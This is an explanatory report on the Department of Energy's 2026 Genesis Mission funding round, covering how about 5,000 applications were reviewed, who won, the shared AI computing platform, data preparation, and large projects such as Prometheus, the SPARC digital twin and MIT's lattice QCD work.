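The other criteria were more conventional. Reviewers looked for sound methods, a realistic timeline and a plan for dealing with risks. They also checked that the team had the data and AI models it needed. Teams doing applied research had to show that they would test their technology under realistic conditions and had thought about how to scale it up.

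DOE could use both federal employees and outside experts as reviewers. It chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and each team had to list the people who should not review its application, including its senior members' collaborators. These rules may have left few qualified reviewers in specialised fields, because many of the leading experts were probably applicants themselves.

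DOE announced its selections less than three months after the Phase I deadline. If each of the 5,000 applications had used the full five pages allowed for a Phase I technical description, reviewers would have had about 25,000 pages to read. The review section of the call does not specify how many experts had to read each application.

### How officials could depart from the reviews

The final decision belonged to what DOE calls the Selection Official, who had to consider the reviewers' findings. The official could also take into account six "program policy factors":

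- the availability of funds
- relevance to DOE's priorities
- a balance of activities within DOE's programmes
- the applicant's performance under current awards
- stronger partnerships between laboratories, universities, nonprofits and companies
- commitment to sharing results

These factors allow the official to choose a lower-rated application over a higher-rated one. For example, if the three highest-rated applications in a topic all proposed similar work on fusion magnets, the official could fund one and spend the remaining money on a different problem.

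This discretion makes sense because reviewers who judge applications one at a time cannot see whether the whole set is balanced. But "relevance to DOE priorities" is broad enough to justify almost any choice. The factors probably mattered a lot in this round because, with 18 applications for every award, officials likely had many more good proposals than they could fund, often with little difference in quality.

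DOE also checked whether applicants could be trusted with the money, using audit reports and their record on earlier federal awards. It could ask organisations new to DOE funding to show that they were financially stable.

A separate research security review checked résumés and disclosures for signs of undue influence by foreign governments. If DOE found a risk, it could require a person or institution to leave the team, or refuse to fund the project. Applicants cannot appeal the decision, and DOE may share what it finds with other agencies. Researchers who need access to DOE's computers may also have to pass individual vetting, which could affect many of the teams that plan to use the mission's shared platform.

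### How many applied

In its July announcement, the Department of Energy called the response the largest to any funding opportunity in its history but gave no number. The figure of 5,000 comes from its officials' speeches. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, told a conference in June that the call had drawn about 5,000 submissions, compared with a few hundred for a typical major call, MeriTalk reported. At the July summit, Gil spoke of more than 5,000 applications from 800 institutions, according to Apadula's *Inside the Genesis Mission Summit*. Stan and the University of Texas at Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding* also give the figure, but they probably got it from the department, so they do not confirm it independently.

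Dividing 278 by 5,000 gives a selection rate of 5.56 percent. *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, also puts the rate below 5.6 percent. Including the 18 projects that DOE added in October raises it to about 5.9 percent.

The success rate for teams may have been higher. DOE originally advised each partner to apply separately, so a team of three would have filed three applications for one project. If teams filed 1.5 applications on average, the 5,000 applications would have come from about 3,300 teams, and 8.3 percent of teams would have succeeded. DOE officials have not said whether they counted applications or teams.

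Coe's comparison with a typical call also overstates how exceptional the response was. This call combined 98 focus areas from six DOE offices. On average, each focus area drew about 51 applications, of which DOE selected fewer than three in July. Applying for Phase I was also fairly easy, because DOE asked for a short technical description and no letter of intent. Even so, Apadula, who runs a consultancy for applicants, estimates that the response was roughly twice that of any previous DOE call.

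The available money made a low acceptance rate inevitable. Even if DOE had spent all $293.76 million on Phase I projects of the minimum size, $500,000, it could have funded only 587, or less than 12 percent of the applications.

According to 王, Gil said the department had not planned for a success rate of about 5 percent, which he attributed to researchers' enthusiasm. None of these accounts gives the success rate of an earlier DOE competition, so Gil's remark is the best available evidence that the rate was low by the department's standards.

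The rate surprised many researchers. Jaki Noronha-Hostler of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign worried that it could marginalize some research fields. Gil encouraged unsuccessful applicants to keep trying and said that more funding would follow.

Phase I projects must compete again for Phase II, and Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expects only about one in ten to advance. If he is right, about one in 180 of the original applications will have led to a large award in this way.

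### Who won

Universities lead most of the projects, but companies are the largest group of participants:

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Companies make up 46 percent of the participating institutions but lead only 7 percent of the projects. More than 20 companies belong to a single project, Prometheus, according to 王.

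Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16 projects, more than any other institution, according to the project list that the Department of Energy (2026) posted on the day of the summit. Lawrence Berkeley leads 13, Lawrence Livermore ten, Oak Ridge nine and Argonne eight. Los Alamos and Brookhaven lead seven each, and Sandia leads six. Fourteen of the 17 national laboratories lead at least one project. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 23 between them, although the call excluded the challenges reserved for the nuclear weapons agency.

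University projects are spread more thinly. On the list, 98 universities lead at least one project, and 57 of them lead only one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) leads six, and Stanford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison lead five each. DOE's limit of one application per institution in each focus area may have contributed to this spread.

Gil said the selected teams came from all 50 states, Apadula reported. The lead institutions are in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Kansas, Mississippi, Montana, Rhode Island, South Dakota and Wyoming have no lead institutions, so they can be involved only through partners.

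The companies leading projects range from IBM, Halliburton and GE Vernova to start-ups such as Realta Fusion. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA all signed collaboration agreements with DOE in December 2025, but none of them leads a project.

The laboratories' own announcements can give higher totals because they include projects led by others. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports 12 awards, but the laboratory leads only four projects on DOE's list. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) separately lists seven projects that the laboratory leads and 30 to which it contributes. Adding up such announcements would count many projects more than once.

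### What the projects are about

DOE's list does not assign projects to topics, but their titles give a rough idea of the spread:

| Subject or method in the title | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents | about 40 |
| Digital twins | 24 |
| Quantum science and technology | 24 |
| Critical minerals and rare earths | about 20 |
| Foundation models | about 20 |
| Fusion | 14 |
| Clouds, rain and snow | 13 |

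Some projects belong in more than one row, such as a University of Colorado project on digital twins that use AI agents to control fusion devices. The table also misses some projects whose titles do not name their field. One Wisconsin project concerns the stellarator, a type of fusion device, but its title does not include the word "fusion".

Every subject accounts for less than a tenth of the projects. Quantum research has 24, just under 9 percent. The money is distributed less evenly, because $60 million goes to Prometheus.

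More precise figures would require DOE to publish each project's focus area. Its biological and environmental research programme has done this for the projects it supports, in a DOE summary from August.

### Why selection is not yet an award

Selection for negotiations does not commit DOE to pay, according to a note at the end of its July press release. DOE had also warned applicants in the call that a notice of selection did not authorise them to start work. Yet in the press release DOE called the projects "278 awards" and said that teams would begin work "with today's selections".

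The Department of Energy (DOE) used the same wording for this caveat when it announced a separate $320 million for research projects lasting up to five years, so the caveat alone is no reason to think that DOE doubts the Genesis Mission projects.

Negotiations can still change or end a project. The Department of Energy (DOE) may object to the budget, fund only part of the work or ask for special terms. It may also need proof that a recipient can meet federal financial rules. If the two sides cannot resolve such a problem, DOE will not make the award. DOE told applicants that Phase I teams must also submit a plan for managing and sharing their data at this stage, because their applications did not have to include one.

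DOE does not appear to have published a count of signed awards. Such a count could be misleading, because national laboratories work under existing contracts and do not receive separate awards.

### Why DOE counts 297 projects

The first-year total of 297 that the Department of Energy gave in October is one more than its two announcements add up to:

| Announcement | Phase I | Phase II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
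| July | 277 | 1 | 278 |
| October | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Sum | 283 | 13 | 296 |

DOE may have selected one project between the two announcements without publicising it, or it may have miscounted. A withdrawal would not explain the difference, because it would bring the total below 296. The discrepancy hardly affects the selection rate, but it could matter more for the budget if the extra project is a large Phase II one.

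### What DOE has kept private

DOE's July list gives each project's title, lead scientist, institution and location. It omits award amounts, partners' names and reviewers' assessments. DOE tells unsuccessful applicants why it turned them down, but it has not published these explanations or a list of rejected applications.

Without that information, it is impossible to say which kinds of applicant did best. National laboratories lead 31 percent of the selected projects. If they submitted 10 percent of the applications, their success rate was far above average, but if they submitted half, it was below average. Similarly, the 24 quantum projects could reflect a preference at DOE or a large number of quantum applications.

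DOE could answer many of these questions without identifying unsuccessful applicants. It could publish the number of applications and selections for each focus area and type of lead institution, and the number of applications that failed the initial check. To show how much the policy factors mattered, it could also report how many selected projects had lower ratings than rejected ones in the same focus area.

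## What the teams get to work with

Besides money, the Department of Energy (DOE) offers the selected teams access to the Genesis Mission Platform, its shared computing system. Much of the platform is unfinished, and so far it mainly gives small teams a gateway to language models.

DOE showed the platform at the July summit in a prerecorded video. "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today," said Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, as reported in FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Johney Green, director of Savannah River National Laboratory, looked forward to using it "as it emerges". The video came a month before the executive order's deadline for showing the platform at work on a national challenge, but a recorded demonstration of features is weaker evidence that the platform works than results from a team using it.

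### The platform layer by layer

| Layer | In use or on offer | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Aurora, Frontier, Perlmutter | Solstice and Equinox; quantum computers by 2028 |
| American Science Cloud | Single sign-on, project accounts | The cloud's own service for running models |
| Datasets | Catalogue of locations and access methods | Data search through the gateway |
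| AI models | Language models through the gateway | Genesis-Science-1, a model for science |
| Agent software | Basic agent builder, reusable instructions | Agent workflows in the gateway |

The supercomputers are the oldest resource. Early plans for the American Science Cloud relied on three existing Department of Energy (DOE) machines: Aurora at Argonne, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley. Argonne is developing Solstice and Equinox with NVIDIA and Oracle, and both are at an early stage, according to *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre, ALCF. Oak Ridge planned to have another AI computer, Lux, running by July 2026. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Gina Tourassi, Oak Ridge's head of computing, explained that the laboratory operates Lux but leases it. DOE aims to add quantum computers by 2028.

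The American Science Cloud connects these machines. *ModCon* (2026), a set of Department of Energy slides on the models consortium, describes it as a software environment, not a new data centre. Each laboratory now has its own accounts and rules, but a scientist should eventually be able to log in once, find X-ray data at one laboratory, send it to a supercomputer at another and train a model there.

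Scientists at several national laboratories can already use single sign-on with their laboratory logins. Scientists elsewhere, including most university researchers, have to apply for a separate account, although universities lead most of the projects.

Most teams will probably start with the Model Access Gateway. It offers large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. It can also connect models to outside tools. Researchers can use a chat page or write programs that call the models. In the July video, DOE promised "No waiting on procurement", which would spare teams negotiating a contract with each model's supplier.

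DOE describes the gateway inconsistently. The American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it provides agent workflows, data search and model evaluation, but the more detailed *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* lists all three as "planned but not yet active". DOE selected the teams to develop whole workflows, but for now a team that wants an agent to find data, run a simulation and analyse the result has to assemble much of the software itself.

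The American Science Cloud's *Product Catalog* also lists software packages that can run at several laboratories, a model registry and a dataset catalogue. A listing does not prove that a product works. In July, the page for the *AmSC Inference Engine*, a service that would run models, contained only the word "Placeholder" and the status "TBD".

### The models consortium

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, develops shared tools for the teams. Rick Stevens of Argonne directs it. DOE's slides from May 2026 divide the work among four groups:

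- The first builds general AI tools, including software for coordinating agents and methods for testing models and keeping them secure.
- The second writes guides and workflow templates, measures how much AI speeds up research and keeps a leaderboard of models.
- The third catalogues data, sets standards for it and helps prepare it for AI.
- The fourth handles intellectual property and matches outside partners with laboratories.

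ModCon also had 16 early model teams, whose needs shaped the platform's design. One was Prometheus, the $60 million nuclear project. The Department of Energy allowed these teams to enter the 2026 competition, and they probably had an advantage in Phase II, which required early results.

Some of the tools are already public, including software the Department of Energy released in autumn 2026 that gives researchers plain-language guidance on building and evaluating AI systems. Teams can also get ready-made instructions for AI agents and ask for help with data plans and workflows, according to the department's *Request resources*.

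### Meta's models in the first projects

Meta (2026) published an article the day before the summit saying its AI models were "powering the first wave" of Genesis projects. The article covers only one project, SYNAPS-I, which was already one of ModCon's early teams by 7 May, 11 weeks before DOE selected the 278 teams. The article is therefore not evidence that any of the 278 teams use Meta's models.

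Lawrence Berkeley leads SYNAPS-I, which has 60 researchers across five national laboratories. They analyse images from facilities that study materials with X-rays or neutrons. Older detectors captured one image every six seconds, while the newest capture 100,000 a second, far more than people can examine. Much of the analysis is segmentation, which means tracing the boundaries of structures such as plant cells or mineral grains.

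The team uses two Meta models for this. DINOv3 recognises visual patterns and helps identify each structure, and Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3) draws its outline. Meta had trained both on ordinary images, so the researchers trained them further on images from DOE facilities. They then ran the models on 300 A100 AI chips at national computing centres.

The researchers tested the system on X-ray scans of grapevine stems to see how drought affects the vessels that carry water. Meta reports that labelling the scan for each point in time used to take an expert a month and now takes 15 minutes. Scientists can therefore see the result while the experiment is still running. Meta gives no error rate, so it is unclear how much checking the experts still have to do.

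Both models are open-weight, meaning that Meta has published their weights (the numbers set in training) for anyone to download. The laboratories can adapt the models and run them on their own computers without sending data to Meta. Meta mentions no payment or special contract for this use.

SLAC, a national laboratory at Stanford, is also building a "one-click" system to collect and process data for SYNAPS-I, according to Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation* (2026).

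### What other companies supply

Other companies mostly offer hosted services or computing equipment:

| Company | Contribution | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Image models SAM 3 and DINOv3 | Laboratory computers |
| Google | Use of its AI models, cloud credits | Google's servers |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | AI tools and credits | Mainly hosted services |
| NVIDIA and Oracle | Joint development of Solstice and Equinox | Argonne |
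| Microsoft | Secure cloud, AI and science tools | Mainly Microsoft's cloud |
| Reflection AI | Models that DOE can customise | DOE computers |
| Arcee | Training of Genesis-Science-1 | Any suitable computer, once released |

The entry for Microsoft comes from *Genesis Mission* (hekobyls, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Meta was not among the 11 companies that pledged AI tools and computing credits in October. It didn't need to pledge anything to contribute to SYNAPS-I, because its models are free to download.

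In return for its models, the start-up Reflection AI may use DOE's computing power as it works on Genesis projects, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). When it made the agreement in May, it had not yet released a leading open-weight model but planned to do so in 2026.

Companies also contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE launched in February to form partnerships with industry and universities, according to the University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026). TechWerx, run by the nonprofit RTI International, administers the consortium (Department of Energy, 2026). In July DOE counted 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations as members, along with all 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons sites, and was opening the consortium to universities. By late November about 70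 organisations were taking part, Gil told Wilkinson.

### DOE's own open-weight model

On 7 August, the Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme to produce open-weight models for science. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a language model that DOE is developing with Arcee, an American company. Arcee has secured the computing power and handles the training. DOE scientists choose the problems, provide data and test the results. Arcee has promised to release the model by the end of 2026. Even if it does, small teams may have little time to use the model before their six-month reviews, which could begin in late January 2027.

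DOE invited universities, companies and laboratories to contribute text, code, research tasks and tests. The first applications were due after one week, and the chosen contributors had another two weeks to deliver their material. That left little time to clean up a messy dataset, although DOE expects new rounds every three months. The Department of Energy (2026) describes checks on each contribution's scientific value, usage rights and technical fit.

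### Open-weight or hosted models

A team can run an open-weight model on laboratory machines or send requests to a company's hosted model, depending on which suits the task better.

A hosted model is usually cheaper to start using, because the company maintains the hardware and the team may have free credits. An open-weight model is free to download, but running it takes chips and skilled staff. Genesis-Science-1 will have about a trillion parameters, or weights. Stored at one byte each, they would take up about a terabyte of memory. Twelve A100 chips, even of the larger version, could not hold that much.

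Smaller models can be much cheaper. If SYNAPS-I keeps all 300 chips busy for 15 minutes, it uses 75 chip-hours per scan. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, each scan costs $150, far less than a month of an expert's time.

Open-weight models make it easier to protect data, because a laboratory can keep everything on its own systems. Meta, which has an interest in promoting its own open models, points out that national laboratories do not put unpublished data on outside cloud services. However, hosted services can also run in secure government clouds, and the Department of Energy warns that institutions running models locally still need access permissions, audit logs and other controls.

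Open weights also make results easier to repeat. A team can save the exact version it used and give it to others who want to check the result, whereas a company may update or withdraw a hosted model. This could matter in a three-year project, or when a team wants to compare results from before and after its six-month review. Besides the weights, researchers need to record the settings and the instructions they gave the model.

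Hosted models are generally more capable, because companies keep most of their strongest language models closed. That matters for writing complex code or planning a long series of experiments. For a narrow task such as tracing vessels in a scan, a smaller model that researchers have adapted to their own data may be better. Many teams will probably want a hosted model to help write the software and an open one to analyse confidential data.

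### How DOE allots computing time

Being selected does not give a team automatic access to the platform. DOE allots resources to projects, not to individual scientists. The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* describes the process for Phase I teams:

1. The lead scientist fills in a questionnaire about the resources the project needs.
2. If DOE approves, the project receives an "exploratory" allocation on the gateway.
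3. The lead scientist applies for an account and registers the project.
4. Other members apply for accounts, and the lead scientist admits them to the project.
5. The team can then start work, and its use of the chat page counts against the project's allocation.

Only approved Phase I teams can currently use the American Science Cloud. Prometheus and the 12 large projects from October presumably have to get computing time elsewhere, for example directly from a partner laboratory.

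DOE does not appear to have said how much computing time it has set aside, or how it would divide that time if teams asked for more than that. In April it added the "availability of computational resources" to the factors that officials could consider when choosing projects. It can still reject the chosen teams' requests for computing time, reduce their allocations or make them wait.

Routine analysis alone seems unlikely to cause a shortage. If all 277 small teams from July ran a job the size of SYNAPS-I's once a day, they would need about 20,800 chip-hours a day, or some 870 chips running continuously. Perlmutter has roughly 7,000 chips of this type, but many other researchers share them. Training large models takes far more computing power. Demand could also peak before the six-month reviews, which many teams will face at about the same time. A team that falls behind can ask to postpone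 its review by up to three months.

### Security rules for data and users

The executive order requires DOE to run the platform under federal rules on cybersecurity, classified information and supply chains. The platform may hold companies' proprietary data as well as government and public datasets. Outside partners must follow common rules for handling data and comply with privacy and export-control law. DOE must also vet users before giving them access.

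Staff must approve a new user's account application, and the project's leaders must agree to admit the person. Some laboratory logins work only from the laboratory's network or through a secure connection. The Department of Energy plans to run agent software on both open and classified systems, according to its *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

Agents make access control harder. An agent working for a scientist may be able to open every file the scientist can, including files it does not need. It could then copy confidential data into a request to a hosted model. Teams therefore have to restrict what each agent can read and where it can send information, and keep a record of what it does.

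### The work left on the data

Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort". According to Zhang, Gil had told Congress a year earlier that data was "the heart of the equation".

Suppose two laboratories have tested the same alloy. One recorded temperatures in Celsius and the other in kelvin, and one left its instrument settings in a paper notebook. A researcher could ask a colleague about the discrepancies, but a model trained on the combined files might mistake the difference in units for a difference in the metal. Someone has to convert the units, add the missing settings, remove faulty measurements and establish who may use the data, and often only specialists in the field can do this.

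ModCon's data group is trying to automate part of the work. It wants each dataset to have a standard description of its contents and terms of use that people and AI agents can search. This would make data easier to find but would not supply measurements that nobody recorded.

The size of the data is another difficulty. DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities produce tens of petabytes a year, according to Meta. Sending one petabyte over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, even at full speed. For very large datasets, it can be easier to run the model where the data is stored.

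Small teams have only nine months, so they cannot wait for DOE to finish this work. Those with clean data can start testing their AI methods immediately, but others may spend much of their project preparing files.

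## The large three-year projects

Most of the teams the Department of Energy (DOE) selected have nine months, but 13 have three years and far larger budgets. DOE chose the first of these Phase II projects, a nuclear energy project called Prometheus, in July 2026. It added 12 more in October, for a combined $159 million. All 13 teams skipped Phase I, so they needed early results showing that AI helps. The public evidence for such results is uneven. Physicists in a project led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have measured their gains in detail, while the laboratories leading Prometheus and a chip-design project have mostly published goals.

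### Prometheus

Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, which is to receive $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money. That is four times the upper size DOE had envisioned for a Phase II project. The team wants to build a software platform that companies can use throughout the life of a reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* describes uses for AI at each stage:

- **Design:** AI proposes reactor designs, analyses them and helps verify them.
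- **Licensing:** It drafts the safety documents that regulators need, in a form that lets a reader trace where the content came from.
- **Building:** It plans manufacturing and the order of construction work, and helps with inspections.
- **Operation:** It monitors the plant, looks for anomalies and recommends actions to human operators.

A shared digital record is meant to connect these stages, so that if an engineer changes the diameter of a cooling pipe, for example, the safety analysis and construction plan change too. The laboratory is also turning decades of DOE nuclear records into a searchable knowledge base.

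Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* called Prometheus a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The laboratory's plans are more cautious. One of its five workstreams is named "autonomous operations", but people would still oversee the reactor.

The current partner list has four national laboratories, four universities and 25 companies. The companies include the reactor developers TerraPower, X-energy, Oklo and Westinghouse; the builder Kiewit; and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and NVIDIA. No major electric utility is on the list, which could be a weakness because utilities have the best data on what it costs to run a commercial reactor.

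The companies have promised far more than DOE. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026), they have pledged over $200 million towards the project's costs, along with $30 million in capital. The project's website counts the $30 million in cash as part of the $200 million, so about 85 percent of the contribution is in kind, such as computers, software and data.

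Companies that contribute at least $10 million, in cash or in kind, get a seat on the board of the industry consortium that helps set the project's priorities. Other members sit on an advisory board that suggests uses for the platform and assesses it every quarter. This should keep the software useful to industry. The laboratory calls these assessments "independent", although they come from companies with a stake in the platform.

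#### Half of what?

The team aims to halve both the time it takes to deploy a reactor and the cost of operating one. Idaho and NVIDIA announced this goal in February, before the award, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). It closely follows DOE's own challenge for nuclear power.

The laboratory has not named a reference reactor or given the number of years or the operating cost it wants to halve. It promises to record a baseline for each task before using AI on it, and to publish the baselines and test methods at each major milestone so that others can reproduce the results. This is a sound way to test AI on a single task, such as writing a chapter of a safety report, but getting from there to the overall goal is much harder.

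Suppose a reactor takes 12 years: two for design, three for licensing and seven for construction. If AI halves the time for design and licensing, the total falls to nine and a half years, a saving of about a fifth. To reach six years, the builders would also have to halve the construction time, much of which is spent pouring concrete, welding and waiting for large parts. The operating cost of a new reactor will be unknown until one has run for some time, which is unlikely within the three-year project.

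#### What a regulator would still check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, would still have to judge for itself whether a design is safe. Its staff need to know that the reactor would shut down and stay cool in an accident, and that the computer codes behind the safety analysis agree with experiments. If AI did part of the analysis, they would also want to know which part, what data it relied on and whether a qualified engineer checked it. Traceable documents would help them check this.

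Preparing an application in half the time does not by itself shorten the NRC's review, and poor drafts could prompt more questions. Inspectors must still check that the builders follow the approved design. Before an AI system could advise operators on anything that affects safety, the NRC would have to consider what happens when the system misses a fault or recommends the wrong action.

The laboratory says the team has built and validated a prototype, but its website gives no measured savings. The team plans to put a first production version on the Genesis Mission Platform by March 2027. Companies could also buy access through commercial cloud marketplaces, or run the software on their own systems to protect confidential designs.

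### The projects chosen in October

The October projects are smaller and mostly concern basic science. The table lists nine of the 12, as described by the Department of Energy:

| Project | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC digital twin | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Simulate and optimise the operation of a fusion machine |
| RNA structures | University of California San Diego | Expand a database fivefold to train models for designing crops and microbes |
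| Lattice QCD at the Intelligence Frontier | MIT | Speed up calculations in particle physics |
| MAESTRO | University of California Irvine | Map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy |
| AXIS | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Design better processes for extracting rare earths |
| Enzyme design | University of Washington | Predict and design working enzymes |
| AXESS | Fermilab | Design chips for extreme conditions |
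| MOAT-Core | Lawrence Berkeley | Design particle accelerators and run them autonomously |
| ASQC | Harvard University | Correct errors in quantum computers used for science |

To skip Phase I, a team had to show with numbers that its use of AI was on course for a major new capability. In April, the Department of Energy told applicants they had to include preliminary results in which AI had sped up or improved the work. They also had to describe the whole process, from producing data to training and using a model. Applied energy teams had to explain how they would move from a proof of concept to realistic conditions.

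DOE's April guidance did not set a minimum speedup, so a modest improvement on a small test could in principle have been enough. Teams still faced considerable practical hurdles, because DOE did not guarantee computing time and required those that needed an experimental facility to document that its manager would give them access.

These terms favoured teams already in the mission, such as Prometheus, which had nine months of earlier funding. MIT's partners had worked on FemtoMind, a project for the American Science Cloud that applies AI agents to particle physics calculations. Fermilab lists FemtoMind, AXESS and a seven-laboratory accelerator collaboration called MOAT among its contributions to the mission. A group with a good idea but no earlier funding had little chance of meeting the standard by May, although it makes sense to put the largest sums into tested ideas.

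### A digital twin of SPARC

A digital twin is a simulation of a real machine that engineers keep correcting wherever its predictions disagree with the machine's sensor readings. In one of the small projects selected in July, a Penn State team is building twins of chemical reactors to predict how catalysts will perform and recommend operating conditions.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company spun out of MIT in 2018, is building SPARC in Devens, Massachusetts. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, so that its particles fuse and release energy. By 2027, the company wants SPARC to produce more energy than it consumes. The company then plans to build a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia and connect it to the grid in the early 2030s, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI digital twin for SPARC*.

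SPARC will run in pulses, and between pulses physicists will have to choose the settings for the next one. Detailed plasma simulations could guide them, but many take weeks. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' solution is to train surrogate models on the results of those simulations. In *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion*, the company says it expects such models to run "millions of times faster". At a million times the speed, a two-week simulation would take just over a second, fast enough to use in the control room.

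The twin will combine these surrogates with conventional simulations and a 3D model of the machine's more than two million parts. Parts move during operation, as the magnets cool and contract and the vacuum vessel heats up and expands, so engineers need the 3D model to check that nothing collides.

The company has already built one fast surrogate, HEAT-ML, with Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Oak Ridge. It finds magnetic shadows on the divertor, the part of a tokamak that takes some of the most intense heat. Magnetic shadows are areas that other surfaces shelter from the heat flowing along magnetic field lines. A conventional program called HEAT finds them by calculating where the field lines meet the 3D shape of the components. SciTechDaily reported that HEAT-ML cuts the time for this from about half an hour to milliseconds.

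*Shadow masks predictions in SPARC tokamak plasma-facing components using HEAT code* explains why the method can be so fast. The researchers trained the model on shadow maps that HEAT had produced for many plasma conditions. The model predicts new maps from just three inputs: the plasma current, the angle of the magnetic field and a measure of how tightly the field lines twist near the plasma's edge.

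This is good evidence that surrogates can work for SPARC, but it covers only one part of the machine. Predicting how the plasma will behave is harder. HEAT-ML learned from another program, so it will repeat that program's errors, and it may fail under conditions unlike those in its training data. The main test will be whether the twin can predict SPARC's next pulse, but until SPARC runs, the company can compare its surrogates only with other simulations and with data from other machines.

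It is also unclear how much the federal money adds. The company announced the twin with NVIDIA and Siemens in January 2026 (Nuclear News, *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin*, 2026), two months before DOE opened its competition. It had raised almost $3 billion by then, and an award of $13.25 million, the average for the October projects, would be less than half a percent of that.

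### MIT's work on the strong force

The MIT project concerns quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of how gluons bind quarks into protons, neutrons and other particles. Physicists cannot solve its equations by hand for a whole proton. In lattice QCD, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, and a supercomputer generates many random examples, called configurations, of the gluon field on that grid. In the theory, each configuration U has a probability proportional to e^(−S(U)), where the action S(U) is a number calculated from the field.

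To predict a quantity O, such as one related to a particle's mass, they calculate it for N configurations and take the average:

average of O ≈ [O(U₁) + O(U₂) + … + O(U_N)] / N

With independent configurations, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Independent configurations are hard to generate. The standard method produces each configuration by changing the previous one, mostly through local adjustments. On a finer grid, the same physical distance covers more points, so the field needs more updates to change substantially. Physicists call this critical slowing down. In *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) give the computation needed for an independent configuration as proportional to 1/a^z, where a is the distance between grid points and z depends on the method and the quantity.

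Halving the distance between grid points multiplies the number of updates needed for each independent configuration by four if z is 2, and by 32 if z is 5. Each update also takes more computation, because a grid twice as fine in all four dimensions has 16 times as many points. Physicists need fine grids to work out what the result would be with no grid.

#### How AI could help

The MIT group's main tool is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random fields into realistic configurations. Every step in the network is reversible, so physicists can calculate the exact probability q(U) that it produces a given configuration. They then weight each configuration by

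w(U) = e^(−S(U)) / q(U)

Configurations that the network produces too often get a low weight and those it produces too rarely get a high weight, which corrects for the network's mistakes. A poorly trained network makes the calculation inefficient, because a few configurations get most of the weight. But with enough samples the average still approaches the right answer, a guarantee that few other uses of AI in science have.

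A flow must be trained first, which can take a lot of computing time, so it saves time overall only if physicists need enough configurations. As of late 2025, no machine-learning method was the default in the largest lattice calculations, according to Kanwar and colleagues. One reason is that AI researchers mostly work with standard Python tools, while lattice physicists use specialised supercomputer codes. The MIT team plans to use AI agents to help write and adapt such codes.

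#### What the team had already measured

*Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows* (Abbott, Boyda and colleagues, March 2026) used flows for an easier task. The researchers started with existing configurations and used a flow to change each one slightly, as if the action had a small extra term. The difference between the original and changed results reveals properties of particles, and much of the random noise cancels out. Variance, the square of the statistical error, fell by a factor of 10 to 60 in their main tests.

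The flow also takes computing time, so a large fall in variance does not always save money:

| Quantity | Fall in variance | Computing cost for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Glueballs (particles made of gluons), without quarks | about 50 times | about 5 times higher |
| Glueballs, with quarks | about 10 times | about the same |
| Gluons' share of the momentum of a pion, a light particle | about 10 times | about 8 times lower |

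Training was cheap because the researchers trained the flows on small grids and then used them on much larger ones. For the pion, they trained on a grid of 256 points and used the flows on one of 131,072. Training took about 4,000 hours on an A100 chip, or $8,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. But their simulated pion was almost four times as heavy as a real one, which makes the calculation easier. Abbott and colleagues expect the advantage to grow under more realistic conditions, where producing configurations takes more computation.

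These results clearly show that AI can help, which is what DOE asked for. They are not evidence that the team has overcome critical slowing down, because it applied the flows to configurations that the standard method had already produced. Other researchers have reduced the slowdown with flows, but on problems much smaller than the most advanced calculations.

The variance results may not support the team's first-year target. William Detmold and Phiala Shanahan of MIT presented their plans at a workshop in March, and their slides, *Lattice QCD at the Intelligence Frontier*, cite those results as the basis for an expected gain of more than ten times in precision. If precision means the size of the error, a tenfold gain requires a hundredfold fall in variance. A fall of 10 to 60 times makes the error only about three to eight times smaller.

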